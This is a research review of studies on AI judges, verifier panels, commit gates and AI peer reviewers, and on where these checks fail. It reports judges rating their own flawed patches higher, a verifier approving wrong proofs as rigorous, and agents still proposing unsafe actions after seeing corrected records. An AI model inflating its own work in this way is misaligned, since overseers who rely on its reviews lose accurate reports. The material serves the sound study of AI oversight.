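A laboratory can prevent a model from favouring its own output by using a different model as the judge. Goel and colleagues tested whether judges also favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges without an answer key marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 hard questions. The models also answered multiple-choice versions of the questions, which Goel and colleagues used to measure each model's true accuracy and, with CAPA, its similarity to each judge.

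As judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%, so the judge had ranked the less accurate model higher.

Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 across the whole set. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still significant for all nine judges, ranging from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma models.

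Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves, but shared errors could produce the result without any favouritism. Models with a high CAPA tend to give the same wrong answers, and a judge without an answer key will probably approve a wrong answer that it would have given itself, even if the answer came from another developer's model.

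### The same code in a different place

A coding agent often reviews its code in the same conversation where it wrote it. The code then appears in the model's own turn, whereas code that a user pastes into a new conversation appears in the user's turn. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether this difference changes how models judge the code. They had models write patches (changes to a program's code) for real software problems and rate how likely the patches were to be correct. Automated tests showed which patches worked.

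The experiment measured the probability that the model would rate a working patch higher than a failing one. This was 0.99 when the model saw its patch in a new conversation, as part of a user's message. It fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply. In the last two settings, ratings rose mainly for patches that didn't work.

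Placing another model's patch in the judge's own turn hardly affected the judge's accuracy. The bias in this test therefore seems to occur only when the judge wrote the patch and the patch is presented as its own earlier work. A laboratory that tests a self-reviewing agent on a fixed collection of code the agent did not write would miss this bias.

The evidence for the contrast between models is a little weaker than it looks. In the ratings that Khullar and colleagues plot, GPT-5 judges its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 judges GPT-5's, so the judge changes as well as its relationship to the author. The fall from 0.99 to 0.89 avoids this problem because the model judges its own patches both times. But 0.99 is so high that the failing patches were probably easy to spot, and the effect on subtler faults could be larger or smaller.

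### Labels on work without a style

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the experiment so that no judge could recognise its own phrasing. Instead of writing prose, ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, doing so 30 times. Their choices differed enough that a simple classifier could still match a selection to its model 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

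All ten models then rated every selection from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities, without being told which model had made it. Seven gave their own selections a higher average score than the others'. The gap was largest for Kimi K2.6, which gave its own selections an average of 4.9 and the others' 3.8, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues concluded that self-preference disappeared once they adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and how generously each judge scored.

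That conclusion depends on the analysis. In the simplest one, with all ten judges, self-preference was a statistically significant 0.18 points. It vanished when Chae and colleagues left out two judges that gave most selections one of two adjacent scores. It was also not significant when they kept all ten judges but allowed the effect to differ between them. The effect then had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.6 points across judges, so some may well favour their own work while others do the reverse.

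The labels had a much clearer effect. In a second experiment, each selection was labelled as either the judge's own or another language model's, and half of the labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher, and who had really chosen them made no detectable difference. Six judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second.

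Chae and colleagues repeated this with 90 research proposals, which are closer to what an AI reviewer would read. A model outside the experiment first rewrote them all in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. These shifts are small, but they could decide between two proposals with similar scores.

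A label saying who wrote a piece of work probably has a small effect on a model's ratings, and placing the work in the model's own turn probably has a larger one. The two studies seem to conflict on the effect of labels. In a separate test on insecure code, Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written the code hardly changed its ratings, and that only the code's place in the conversation had a strong effect. But ratings varied by up to about half a point out of ten between labels, so they could have missed an effect as small as the one on research proposals.

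The two studies conflict less over blind judging. In both, judges showed little sign of favouritism when they saw the work in a new conversation with no hint of its author. The own-error effect that Jin and colleagues found with authorship hidden may come from a judge repeating its earlier mistake. Chae and colleagues tested choices of story ingredients, which contain no such mistake, so their blind result can't show that anonymity protects against errors that the experimenter and the checker share.

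### Grading by rubric

A rubric breaks a judgement into separate yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a text contains no commas. This leaves less room for taste, so it might also reduce self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this with 12 judges in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own output by the rate at which it wrongly passes output from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

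On instructions that a program can check, such as the one about commas, the judges' ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1. In a second test, each judge predicted whether a program would pass a series of hidden tests. Most of the ratios were clearly above 1, including 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for gpt-oss-120b and 20 for GPT-5.

GPT-5's figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the model judged 97% of the tests correctly. A ratio of 20 could mean that it wrongly passed 40% of its own failures and 2% of everyone else's. A strong programming model's failures are also harder to spot, since it mostly fails on hard problems. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by how difficult all 12 judges had found them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. The ratio for gpt-oss-120b fell to 1.1 and 2.0 in the two hardest groups,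 and neither was clearly different from 1.

The remaining effect may come from the judge misreading the problem the same way twice, as can happen when a model writes tests for its own program, rather than from favouritism. A precise criterion doesn't prevent this if the judge still has to work out whether the program meets it.

Pombal and colleagues report a similar effect for models from the judge's own family, including on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria. Their detailed HealthBench scores support this only weakly. After adjustment for each judge's general leniency, the two larger Gemma judges overrated the smallest Gemma model by 3.1 and 4.4 points out of 100. But one Qwen judge overrated the same model by 4.9, and the larger Gemma judges slightly underrated each other. GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points and underrated its relative gpt-oss-120b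 by 1.5. The reference scores came from a vote of five judges from different families, which probably hides some bias. Still, the HealthBench scores show self-preference much more clearly than preference for relatives.

Judges favoured their own output considerably more when they had to choose between two answers than when they used a rubric, though a rubric was no better than asking for a single score. On HealthBench, this bias was stronger on criteria that penalise a fault than on ones that reward a merit. This is a problem for reviewing experiments, where much of the work is looking for faults.

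### What the remedies achieve

The easiest remedies are to remove the author's name, so that the label can't influence the judge, and to give the judge the work in a new conversation, so that the work doesn't appear as the judge's own earlier turn.

The judge may still recognise its own writing. Mahbub and Feng tried to prevent this by replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judge then compared the altered answer with a rival's. Both answers were about a long passage of text, and only the rival's was right. The table shows how often each judge chose the rival's answer.

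| Judge | Original wording | Two synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28% | 31% |
| Kimi K2 | 29% | 32% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 61% | 64% |

Changing two words had a small effect, even though human raters saw no difference in quality between the two versions. Three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two times in three. Restyling program code also helped somewhat. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, accuracy improved against five of six rival models, and with Llama-3.1-70B against three.

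Mahbub and Feng then had the judge rewrite the rival's answer in its own words, so that both answers sounded alike. They expected self-preference to fall again, but it rose. Their explanation is that a judge without stylistic clues chooses the answer it agrees with. Alternatively, the judge may paraphrase an argument badly when it thinks the conclusion is wrong, which would weaken the rival's answer.

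Rewriting worked better for Chen and colleagues, who had a third model put both answers into the same style. The DBG score fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3% to 1.4% for Llama-3.1-70B. Their questions were open-ended requests for help, where style makes up more of the evidence available to a judge. They also reduced self-preference by training two models on the same data, but that is a poor choice for a laboratory that wants the model checking an experiment to make different mistakes from the model running it.

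Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers on several separate qualities before reaching a verdict, and report that this reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. The evidence on whether longer reasoning helps is mixed. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that it reduces harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit once they controlled for guessing, and Qwen judges tended to get worse. Pombal and colleagues found that extra reasoning did not help on instructions that a program can check.

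Another idea is to measure how much a judge overrates its own model and subtract that amount from later scores. Chen and colleagues use such a subtraction to measure bias, but they don't test it as a remedy. It could make a comparison between two models' average scores fairer, but it can't help a judge tell one model's sound reports from its flawed ones, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Suppose a fair judge would give sound reports 8 and flawed ones 4, while a biased judge gives them 8 and 7. If half of the reports are flawed, the average inflation is 1.5 points, and the corrected scores are 6.5 and 5.5, which are still only one point apart instead of four.

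None of these corrections helps when the judge and the experimenter hold the same false belief. Suppose both models think it harmless for test questions to appear in the training data. The judge will approve the leaky fine-tuning experiment even if the report is anonymous and a third model has rewritten it in neutral prose. A rubric could help if it required that no question appear in both files, because the judge would then have to compare them even if it thought overlap was harmless. But someone who doesn't share the belief would have to write that requirement.

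## Trials of model panels and of checks that use different evidence

Researchers have tried two ways to catch errors that an AI checker may share with the AI experimenter. One is to have more models check the work, in the hope that at least one catches the error. The other is to give the checkers evidence that the experimenter never had, such as new data or the result of a test.

### Nine judges and a doubtful answer key

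Kohli tested a panel of nine judges from seven model families. On two datasets the judges decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and on a third they chose the better of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority label counted as the right answer.

On the first dataset, MNLI, the judges' errors had an average φ of 0.39, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the average judge. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy.

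That estimate came from a simulation in which Kohli divided the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, measured how often each judge gave each label in each group, and used those rates to draw each of the nine votes separately. Difficulty measured this way explained only about 7% of the shortfall. But a sentence pair can be easy for people and hard for every model, so the simulation rules out only the kind of difficulty that shows up as human disagreement.

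All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those labels were right. About one unanimous verdict in eleven was therefore wrong, compared with about one in 5,000 expected if the judges had been independent.

The answer key makes these figures hard to interpret. Kohli chose equal numbers of items with low, medium and high human disagreement, so many have no clear answer. If 45 people choose one label and 40 choose another, nine models that all choose the second label are scored as making nine shared errors. The models also chose "contradiction" too often, which accounts for about half of the mistaken labels on items that all nine got wrong. They may have applied that label more broadly than the annotators did.

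Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, though. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. It was worth 2.0 votes on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers and the correct choice doesn't depend on a vote among annotators.

| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
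| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (explanations) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (pairs of answers) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every test, but Kohli identified it after seeing the answers. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, so a laboratory that picked its judge on the first dataset would have picked the wrong one for the second. A panel is a reasonable hedge for someone who doesn't know which judge to trust, but with a few hundred labelled cases they could identify the best judge, which might do better alone than the panel of nine.

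More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Kohli tried giving more accurate judges more weight and using a standard statistical method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's actual performance and the performance predicted for independent judges.

### Panels that beat every member

A panel with just as few effective votes can work well on another task. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) ran seven models with three prompts each to get 21 verdicts on whether a product description supports a stated fact, such as the product's colour. The verdicts were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but their majority was at least as accurate as each of the 21 model-and-prompt combinations. Three models from different families, with one prompt each, reached 91.8% accuracy, while three prompts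 to one family reached 89.9%.

An expert also audited 100 unanimous verdicts and overturned none, which is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. The relevant facts are usually in the description, so the models have little opportunity to share a misconception. The effective number of votes was nearly the same here as in Kohli's study, so it was a poor guide to the reliability of unanimous verdicts.

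The audit, however, covered only verdicts that matched the label assigned by the researchers' own generation process. Experts settled the 1,416 cases where the panel's majority disagreed with that label. Scarinci and colleagues report that the panel was right in 786 of them, the original label in 470, and neither in 160. A laboratory that automatically let the panel overrule the original label would have been right in only 56% of these cases.

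### Solving the problem instead of judging it

Panels seem to help most when each model works out its own answer. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem. Four models from different developers, including Qwen, then each solved the problem once without seeing those solutions, and Liu used their most common answer to choose which of the 12 solutions to keep.

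On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen's most common answer was right 11 times. The panel's choice was right 17 times, on every problem where at least one of the 12 solutions was correct. When a model scored the 12 solutions itself, its choice was right nine times. The panel's advantage was much smaller on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, where it scored 35.9% compared with 33.3% for Qwen's most common answer. That difference could be due to chance.

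The likely reason for the advantage is that wrong answers to a maths problem can differ. If two models answer 204, a third answers 31 and a fourth 118, then 204 wins even though half of the panel may be wrong. The danger is that every model gives the same wrong answer. Liu calculates the probability of this for a panel of M models as:

shared-error floor = s^M × E[(1 − p)^M]

Here p is the probability that a model gets a particular problem right, E averages over problems of different difficulty, and s is the probability that a model gives the most popular wrong answer when it is wrong.

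If four models are each right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, then under Liu's assumptions about how difficulty varies, all four are wrong on about 9.3% of problems. How often they agree on the same wrong answer depends on s, the chance that a wrong model gives the most popular wrong answer. If s is 0.2, all four give that answer on about one problem in 6,700. If s is 0.7, they do so on 2.2% of problems. For reviewers who can only approve or reject, s is 1 because there is only one wrong verdict on each problem, so all four agree on it in the full 9.3% of cases.

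Liu found no unanimous wrong answers on the 2024 and 2025 competition problems, but found them on 3.0% of the GPQA questions and 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options per question.

This favours using several replicators over several reviewers, as long as the replicators don't share the source of the error. If they all download the leaky files from the fine-tuning experiment, they will all get about 12%.

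### Three disputed proofs

The system *VIVA LA VIDA* searches for proofs on an open problem in coding theory, which is to find what fraction of a two-way conversation an adversary can erase while the message still gets through. The answer is known to lie between 3/5 and 2/3. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) ran the system for 186 hours and accepted a claimed proof only if GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all approved it.

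Twelve attempts at the open problem reached these verifiers. Gemini approved three, each of which claimed that the answer is exactly 2/3, and described one as "mathematically rigorous, complete". GPT rejected all three. A laboratory that relied on Gemini alone would have accepted them as solutions.

No expert has judged the three proofs, although Xu and colleagues report no progress on the problem itself. It is also unclear whether a different model was needed to catch the errors. Gemini wrote the proofs in the runs that produced ten of the 12 attempts, so it must have written at least one of the proofs it approved. A second, separate review by Gemini might have rejected that proof too, but Xu and colleagues didn't try one.

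The panel also had a fault that made 10 of its 12 rejections inevitable, though they looked like caution. In those 10 cases, Claude's reply was unreadable or never arrived, and the system recorded this as a rejection, so unanimous approval was impossible however good the proof. Recording failed replies separately from rejections would have exposed the problem immediately.

Material from the reviews then entered the evidence for later attempts. The system collected useful intermediate results in a shared library, and 24 of the 93 it added came from reviews of rejected proofs. One was a reviewer's correction of faulty arithmetic, which the library stored as a separate result without recording that it came from such a review. The library later included almost all of the 24 in its answers to models working on new proofs. Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether this did any harm, but it shows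 how the next experimenter and the next checker can come to share material from an earlier checker.

### How many approvals to require

Unanimity was one possible rule for those three verifiers, and a majority was another. The right choice depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Li and Hai score a rule by its expected loss, which, up to a constant, is:

loss = false rejection rate + κ × false acceptance rate

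κ is the odds that a report is flawed, multiplied by how many times worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection. If 20% of reports are flawed, the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If a false acceptance is ten times as bad, κ is 2.5.

Suppose five checkers each approve 90% of sound reports and 20% of flawed ones, and their mistakes on sound reports are independent. The third column of the table assumes their mistakes on flawed reports are also independent. The last column uses the earlier mix of easy and hard errors, where each checker misses 5% of the easy errors and 80% of the hard ones.

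| Approvals required | Sound reports rejected | Flawed reports accepted, independent misses | Flawed reports accepted, easy and hard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 18.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.7% | 14.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 41.0% | 0.03% | 6.6% |

When κ is 2.5, requiring four approvals gives the lowest loss in both cases. If a false acceptance is 40 times as bad as a false rejection, κ is 10. Requiring four approvals is then still best if the misses are independent, but requiring all five is better with the easy and hard errors. A laboratory that wrongly assumed independence would then have a loss almost 50% higher than necessary.

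In Li and Hai's experiment with 28 models, accounting for the loss from each kind of error helped far more than modelling the correlation between errors. They estimated each model's error rates on half of the items, chose the number of approvals to require, and measured the loss on the other half. Majority voting had a loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold according to the loss from each kind of error, while assuming the models' errors were independent, reduced this to 52.50. Modelling the correlations as well reduced it only to 50.77, though this changed the chosen threshold in about 41% of cases.

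So a laboratory should probably start by deciding how much worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection, and by measuring how often its checkers make each mistake. But Li and Hai tried no value of κ above 4, and in the example above correlation makes the most difference at higher values. Safety research may well need such values, because wrongly clearing a dangerous model could be hundreds of times worse than repeating a sound experiment.

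### A different model or a different source

No voting rule can recover a fact that none of the checkers has seen. Suppose an agent needs a manager's approval to change the structure of a database. The manager has just withdrawn that approval, but a stored copy of the records still shows it. Two checkers that read this copy will both conclude that the change is approved, even if they come from different developers.

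*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps if a second check uses a different model, a different source or both. Agents working on simulated computer systems proposed actions such as restarting a job or changing somebody's access rights, and two checks had to approve each action. The small model Qwen3-4B always did the first check, using records that shared their origin with the agent's. Either Qwen3-4B or Phi-4-mini, a small model from another family, did the second, using either the same records as the first check or a separately maintained copy.

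The table gives the share of unsafe proposals that both checks approved.

| Second check | All faults | Shared records out of date | All records out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 74.2% | 91.5% | 87.4% |
| Different model, same source | 62.9% | 81.7% | 75.3% |
| Same model, separate source | 33.3% | 9.8% | 80.5% |
| Different model, separate source | 22.9% | 7.3% | 41.4% |

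Across all faults, changing the source reduced false acceptance by 41 percentage points, and changing the model reduced it by 11. When only the shared records were out of date, the separate copy showed what had changed, and even the same model usually detected the change.

The advantage nearly disappeared for the same model when every source was out of date. The separate copy then contained the same kind of old information as the shared records, so reading it added little. A second source helps only if it wasn't affected by whatever corrupted the first. In the fine-tuning experiment, new test questions would be a separate source unless their writer copied them from the website that supplied the training data.

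Even the 11-point gain from changing the model may overstate the benefit of model diversity, because Phi-4-mini was also the stricter checker. When reading the shared records, it rejected 31% of safe proposals, compared with 12% for Qwen. Phi-4-mini alone approved 63.6% of unsafe proposals, and requiring Qwen's approval as well reduced this only to 62.9%, because Qwen approved almost all of the same ones. When reading the separate copy, Phi-4-mini rejected 63% of safe proposals, which probably explains much of its lower false acceptance rate when all the records were out of date.

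Zheng and colleagues also replaced the models with simple rule-based checkers whose mistakes were independent by design. Two different checkers still approved 65.9% of unsafe proposals when they read the same source, because independent reasoning doesn't help much if the facts are wrong. The rate was only 22.8% when one checker read the separate copy.

Better evidence helps only if the checker can interpret it. On questions about financial tables, Phi-4-mini rejected every answer. Qwen approved 17% of wrong answers when it read a corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one, so the separate source brought no improvement. Both checkers are very small by current standards and the faults were artificial, so the order of the four results is more trustworthy than their magnitudes.

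Showing the new evidence to the agent that made the mistake was not enough either. In a subset of 192 unsafe proposals, the agents saw the separate copy and could reconsider once, but they still made an unsafe proposal 70% of the time. An experimenter that learns about the leak may likewise keep its conclusion, so someone else has to be able to block the report.

Any of these arrangements can fail if the data changes after it is checked. In a live version of the test, another program sometimes changed the database between the checks and the action. All the policies that relied only on models' checks then let through the same twelve unsafe actions. When the database itself enforced a complete set of conditions as each action was carried out, no unsafe actions got through in 216 runs. The corresponding risk in research is that a reviewer approves one version of a dataset while the reported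 result comes from another.

### One test among several votes

Running a program provides evidence that reading it doesn't, but a laboratory may lose most of the value of that evidence if it only counts it as one more vote on a panel.

Suppose five judges vote 3–2 to approve a program, and the laboratory replaces one judge's vote with the result of an executed test. If that judge had approved the program and it fails the test, the vote becomes 2–3 and the panel rejects it. Had the judges voted 4–1, the same replacement would have produced 3–2, and the panel would still have approved. With an odd number of judges, replacing one vote can change the verdict only when the margin is one vote.

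Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven judges assess 3,241 programs written by AI models, then replaced a randomly chosen judge's vote with the result of a test that ran each program on about a fifth of the checks available for its problem. The replacement raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points on programs where the judges split 4–3 and left it unchanged on all the others. The effective number of votes hardly changed (2.61 before, 2.57 after), so it did not reflect this improvement.

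Close votes made up 16% of the total. Running the test only on close votes gives the same verdicts as running it on every program, which could save money when a test is expensive. But 370 of the panel's 569 errors were on programs where the vote wasn't close, and replacing one vote can't correct those. The executed test alone was right 87.6% of the time and the best judge 87.2%. Both beat the panel, which reached 82.4% on its own and 85.6% when the test decided the close votes.

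Accuracy is a misleading measure here because about 80% of the programs were correct. Shu counted a program as correct if it passed the full set of checks, including those in the executed test. The test therefore never rejected a correct program, and its only errors were approvals of faulty ones. Shu's figures imply that the test approved about 63% of the faulty programs, while the panel approved about 42%. Letting the test decide close votes raised accuracy mainly by approving correct programs that the judges had narrowly rejected, but it also raised the share of faulty programs approved to about 47%.

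A laboratory that mainly wants to avoid false acceptance should therefore let a failed valid check override any number of approving judges, because the failure is close to proof that something is wrong. But a few passed checks are weak evidence that a program is sound, and shouldn't override judges who have found a fault.

### When the unanimous verdicts need checking

Close votes seem the obvious place for extra checks. In Kohli's study, 9% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with 37% of split verdicts, and Shu also found that error rates rose as votes became closer.

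In the nine-voter model by Krishnamaneni and Kurni, a small increase in the voters' error rate on misleading cases can make unanimous verdicts less reliable than those decided by one vote. In this example, a faulty source misleads the group in one case out of ten. If each voter is wrong 80% of the time in those cases, then across all cases verdicts decided by one vote are wrong 26% of the time and unanimous ones 10%. If each voter is wrong 90% of the time in those cases, the figures are about 21% and 24%, so the unanimous verdicts need checking first.

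A laboratory can't tell from the votes alone which of these situations it is in. It would have to check some verdicts of every kind, including unanimous ones, against trusted answers and record which sources each checker used.

### Checking against a specification written beforehand

A reviewer can also work from a written statement of what the code or experiment was supposed to do. In software, an executable specification turns this statement into examples that a computer can run. One example might be that a ten-item list with five items per page must show items six to ten on its last page. If the program shows anything else, the test fails, even if a reviewer thinks the code is correct.

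Zietsman argues that AI review is circular without such a specification. The reviewer has to use the code itself to guess what it was meant to do. A model from another developer may guess differently, but it also has to rely on the code. A specification provides a standard that doesn't depend on what either model learned in training.

In Zietsman's small experiments, executable specifications caught all 15 planted errors, including the diagnosis code error that all four AI reviewers missed. The specifications made no difference for textbook mistakes, such as a loop that stops one step early, because Claude caught all of those without help. They helped when the code broke a convention from a specialist field. For example, one function used the wrong formula to estimate interest rates between two known points. Claude approved it in all five attempts and warned about the order of the data instead.

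This comparison favors specifications because whoever wrote the examples already knew which error to look for. Whoever writes a specification for a real experiment has to anticipate mistakes that nobody has made yet and, as with a rubric, think of each requirement. But people can take their time choosing the requirements before there is a result to defend, and then apply them to every experiment.

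Some requirements can't become an automatic test. A computer can check whether a firm disclosed a conflict of interest within three days, but not whether the conflict was important enough to need disclosing. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, had four models from three developers sort 832 conditions into those that a fixed procedure can settle and those that need judgement. They agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but often disagreed about financial and AI regulations. On the rules for a working AI agent, they tended to make the same mistake, which was to treat a matter of judgement as something that code could check. When all four agreed that code would do, they were right 97% of the time for the regulations but only 83% for the agent's rules. (For both of these sets, a language model had also supplied the reference answers.)

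Rhodes first tried accepting an automatic check if another model's judgement agreed with it. This failed because agreement rose from 30% to 77% across groups of rules, while the share of rules that code could settle stayed the same. Rhodes replaced this with a test of the check itself, which involves altering the facts the check is supposed to depend on and seeing whether its result changes. The check must also use only records that the agent can't edit. For the fine-tuning experiment, someone could copy one test question into the training file and confirm that the overlap check fails, then remove it and confirm that the check passes.

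None of this helps if the specification is wrong. A training file full of lightly reworded test questions will pass a specification that forbids only exact duplicates. If a specification counts only outright lies as deception, a model that has learned to mislead people with true statements will pass, and every replicator that follows the specification will confirm the result. Zietsman accepts that no automatic check can catch this kind of error, because the program does exactly what the specification requires. In software, users are usually the ones who find it. The problem is worse when an AI experimenter wrote the specification itself, because anything it misunderstood about the task is now in the standard that everyone else checks against.

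## Studies of AI reviewers on real and altered papers

Someone reviewing a whole paper has to decide which of perhaps several dozen claims to examine and whether to open the data files. Two equally able AI reviewers might make quite different choices, in which case a second reviewer would be worth having. Some researchers test this by comparing reviews of ordinary papers, and others use papers with planted errors.

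### Good reviews that repeat each other

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI agents that could open the manuscript, the supplementary files and any code. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct, important and backed by enough evidence. They also picked each paper's best and worst human reviewer.

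| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but more of their correct criticisms were important. GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best human on the combined measure, and the other two AI reviewers scored about the same as that person.

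The AI reviews were also much more alike than the human ones. Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper, and counted a match if both objected to the same thing for the same reason. About 21% of the pairs matched when both reviewers were AI systems, compared with about 3% when both were human and 5% when one was AI and one was human.

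The sevenfold gap is partly due to list length. The agents could make at most five criticisms and averaged about four, while the human reviewers averaged about nine. Two identical lists of four match on 4 of 16 possible pairs, or 25%, while two identical lists of nine match on only 9 of 81, or 11%. The AI reviewers therefore came close to the highest overlap that such short lists normally allow, and the human reviewers reached a bit less than a third of theirs. This leaves a threefold difference, but the short lists may also have raised the AI overlap, because a reviewer with room for only five points will tend to choose the obvious ones.

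The human figure is also rather uncertain. GPT-5.4 did the matching, and Kim, Yoon and colleagues corrected for its error rates on 164 pairs that people had labelled. At those rates, about half the matches it reported between human reviewers were false.

The AI reviewers also overlapped in which of the human criticisms they made. One AI reviewer made 27% of them, about as many as another human reviewer would have. Three AI reviewers together made 46%, about what two independent reviewers with the same individual rate would have made. Three independent reviewers would have made 61%. Of the criticisms that the scientists rated highly on all three counts, one AI reviewer made 36% and three made 59%, again about what two independent reviewers would have made, compared with 74% for three.

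So every member of a panel can write better reviews than most people do while the panel as a whole is redundant. An editor who ranked reviewers by average quality would be tempted to replace three people with three AI systems, and would lose about half of the points those people had raised. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel looks much more attractive. About 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing that any human had written, and 82% of those were correct. Several of the scientists praised the agents for reading the submitted code, which occasionally exposed bugs and data leakage that the manuscript didn't reveal. (One admitted to rarely doing this because it takes so long.)

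### Agreement on scores and stock questions

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, used reviewing agents based on GPT-5.1 and Claude to assess 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. The agents' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with the human reviewers' scores. An editor therefore learns less from a second AI score than it might seem, although the correlation doesn't prove that the agents shared mistakes, since two good reviewers would also agree.

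They also measured how similar the reviews were in meaning. On a scale where 1 means identical, AI reviews of the same paper averaged 0.88 and human reviews averaged 0.81. The gap widened when they compared only the weaknesses and questions, so similar summaries of the paper don't fully explain it.

Some of the similarity comes from questions that suit almost any paper. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. A reviewer can ask such a question without noticing anything about the paper, so two reviewers who both ask it haven't confirmed each other's findings.

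The difference was much smaller among reviews actually submitted to the conference. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486 if a detector classed them as fully AI-generated, and 0.467 otherwise. The reviewers who used AI presumably used many models and prompts, and some of the other reviews may also have had AI help.

None of this counts the errors that every reviewer missed, because nobody has a complete list of what is wrong with a real paper.

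### A hundred planted errors

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems, two of them commercial review services. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

Going from 71 to 93 is a large gain, and Litvak concludes that combining models is an effective way to find more errors. But if the systems' misses had been independent, almost nothing would have been left. The expected number of errors that everyone misses is 100 times the product of the eleven miss rates:

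100 × 0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.41 × 0.43 × 0.44 × 0.48 × 0.58 × 0.64 × 0.70 ≈ 0.015

Seven errors escaped all eleven systems. Some of the eleven are the same model with different settings, so it is fairer to base the prediction on only the best system from each of the five suppliers. Even then, only two errors would escape if the five missed errors independently.

In all seven, Litvak had deleted something from the paper. Litvak removed one paper's statement about preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) and its assurance that it reported every measure and exclusion. No system's review included a question about unreported measures, though Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked one. The remaining text contained nothing to object to. The report on the leaky fine-tuning experiment has the same kind of gap, because it omits whether anyone compared the test questions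 with the training data.

The totals can't show whether the systems' misses were correlated in general. They would look much the same if no system could catch the seven omissions and the systems caught or missed the other 93 errors independently of one another. In that case, adding models would be a very good way to find ordinary mistakes but wouldn't help find this kind of omission.

Litvak also made the test harder on purpose, using a second set of errors that relied on deletions, because the models had found nearly all of the first set. The seven errors therefore show that the models share a blind spot, but not how often it matters. Litvak didn't check all 100 errors by hand, so a few of the seven may not be real faults.

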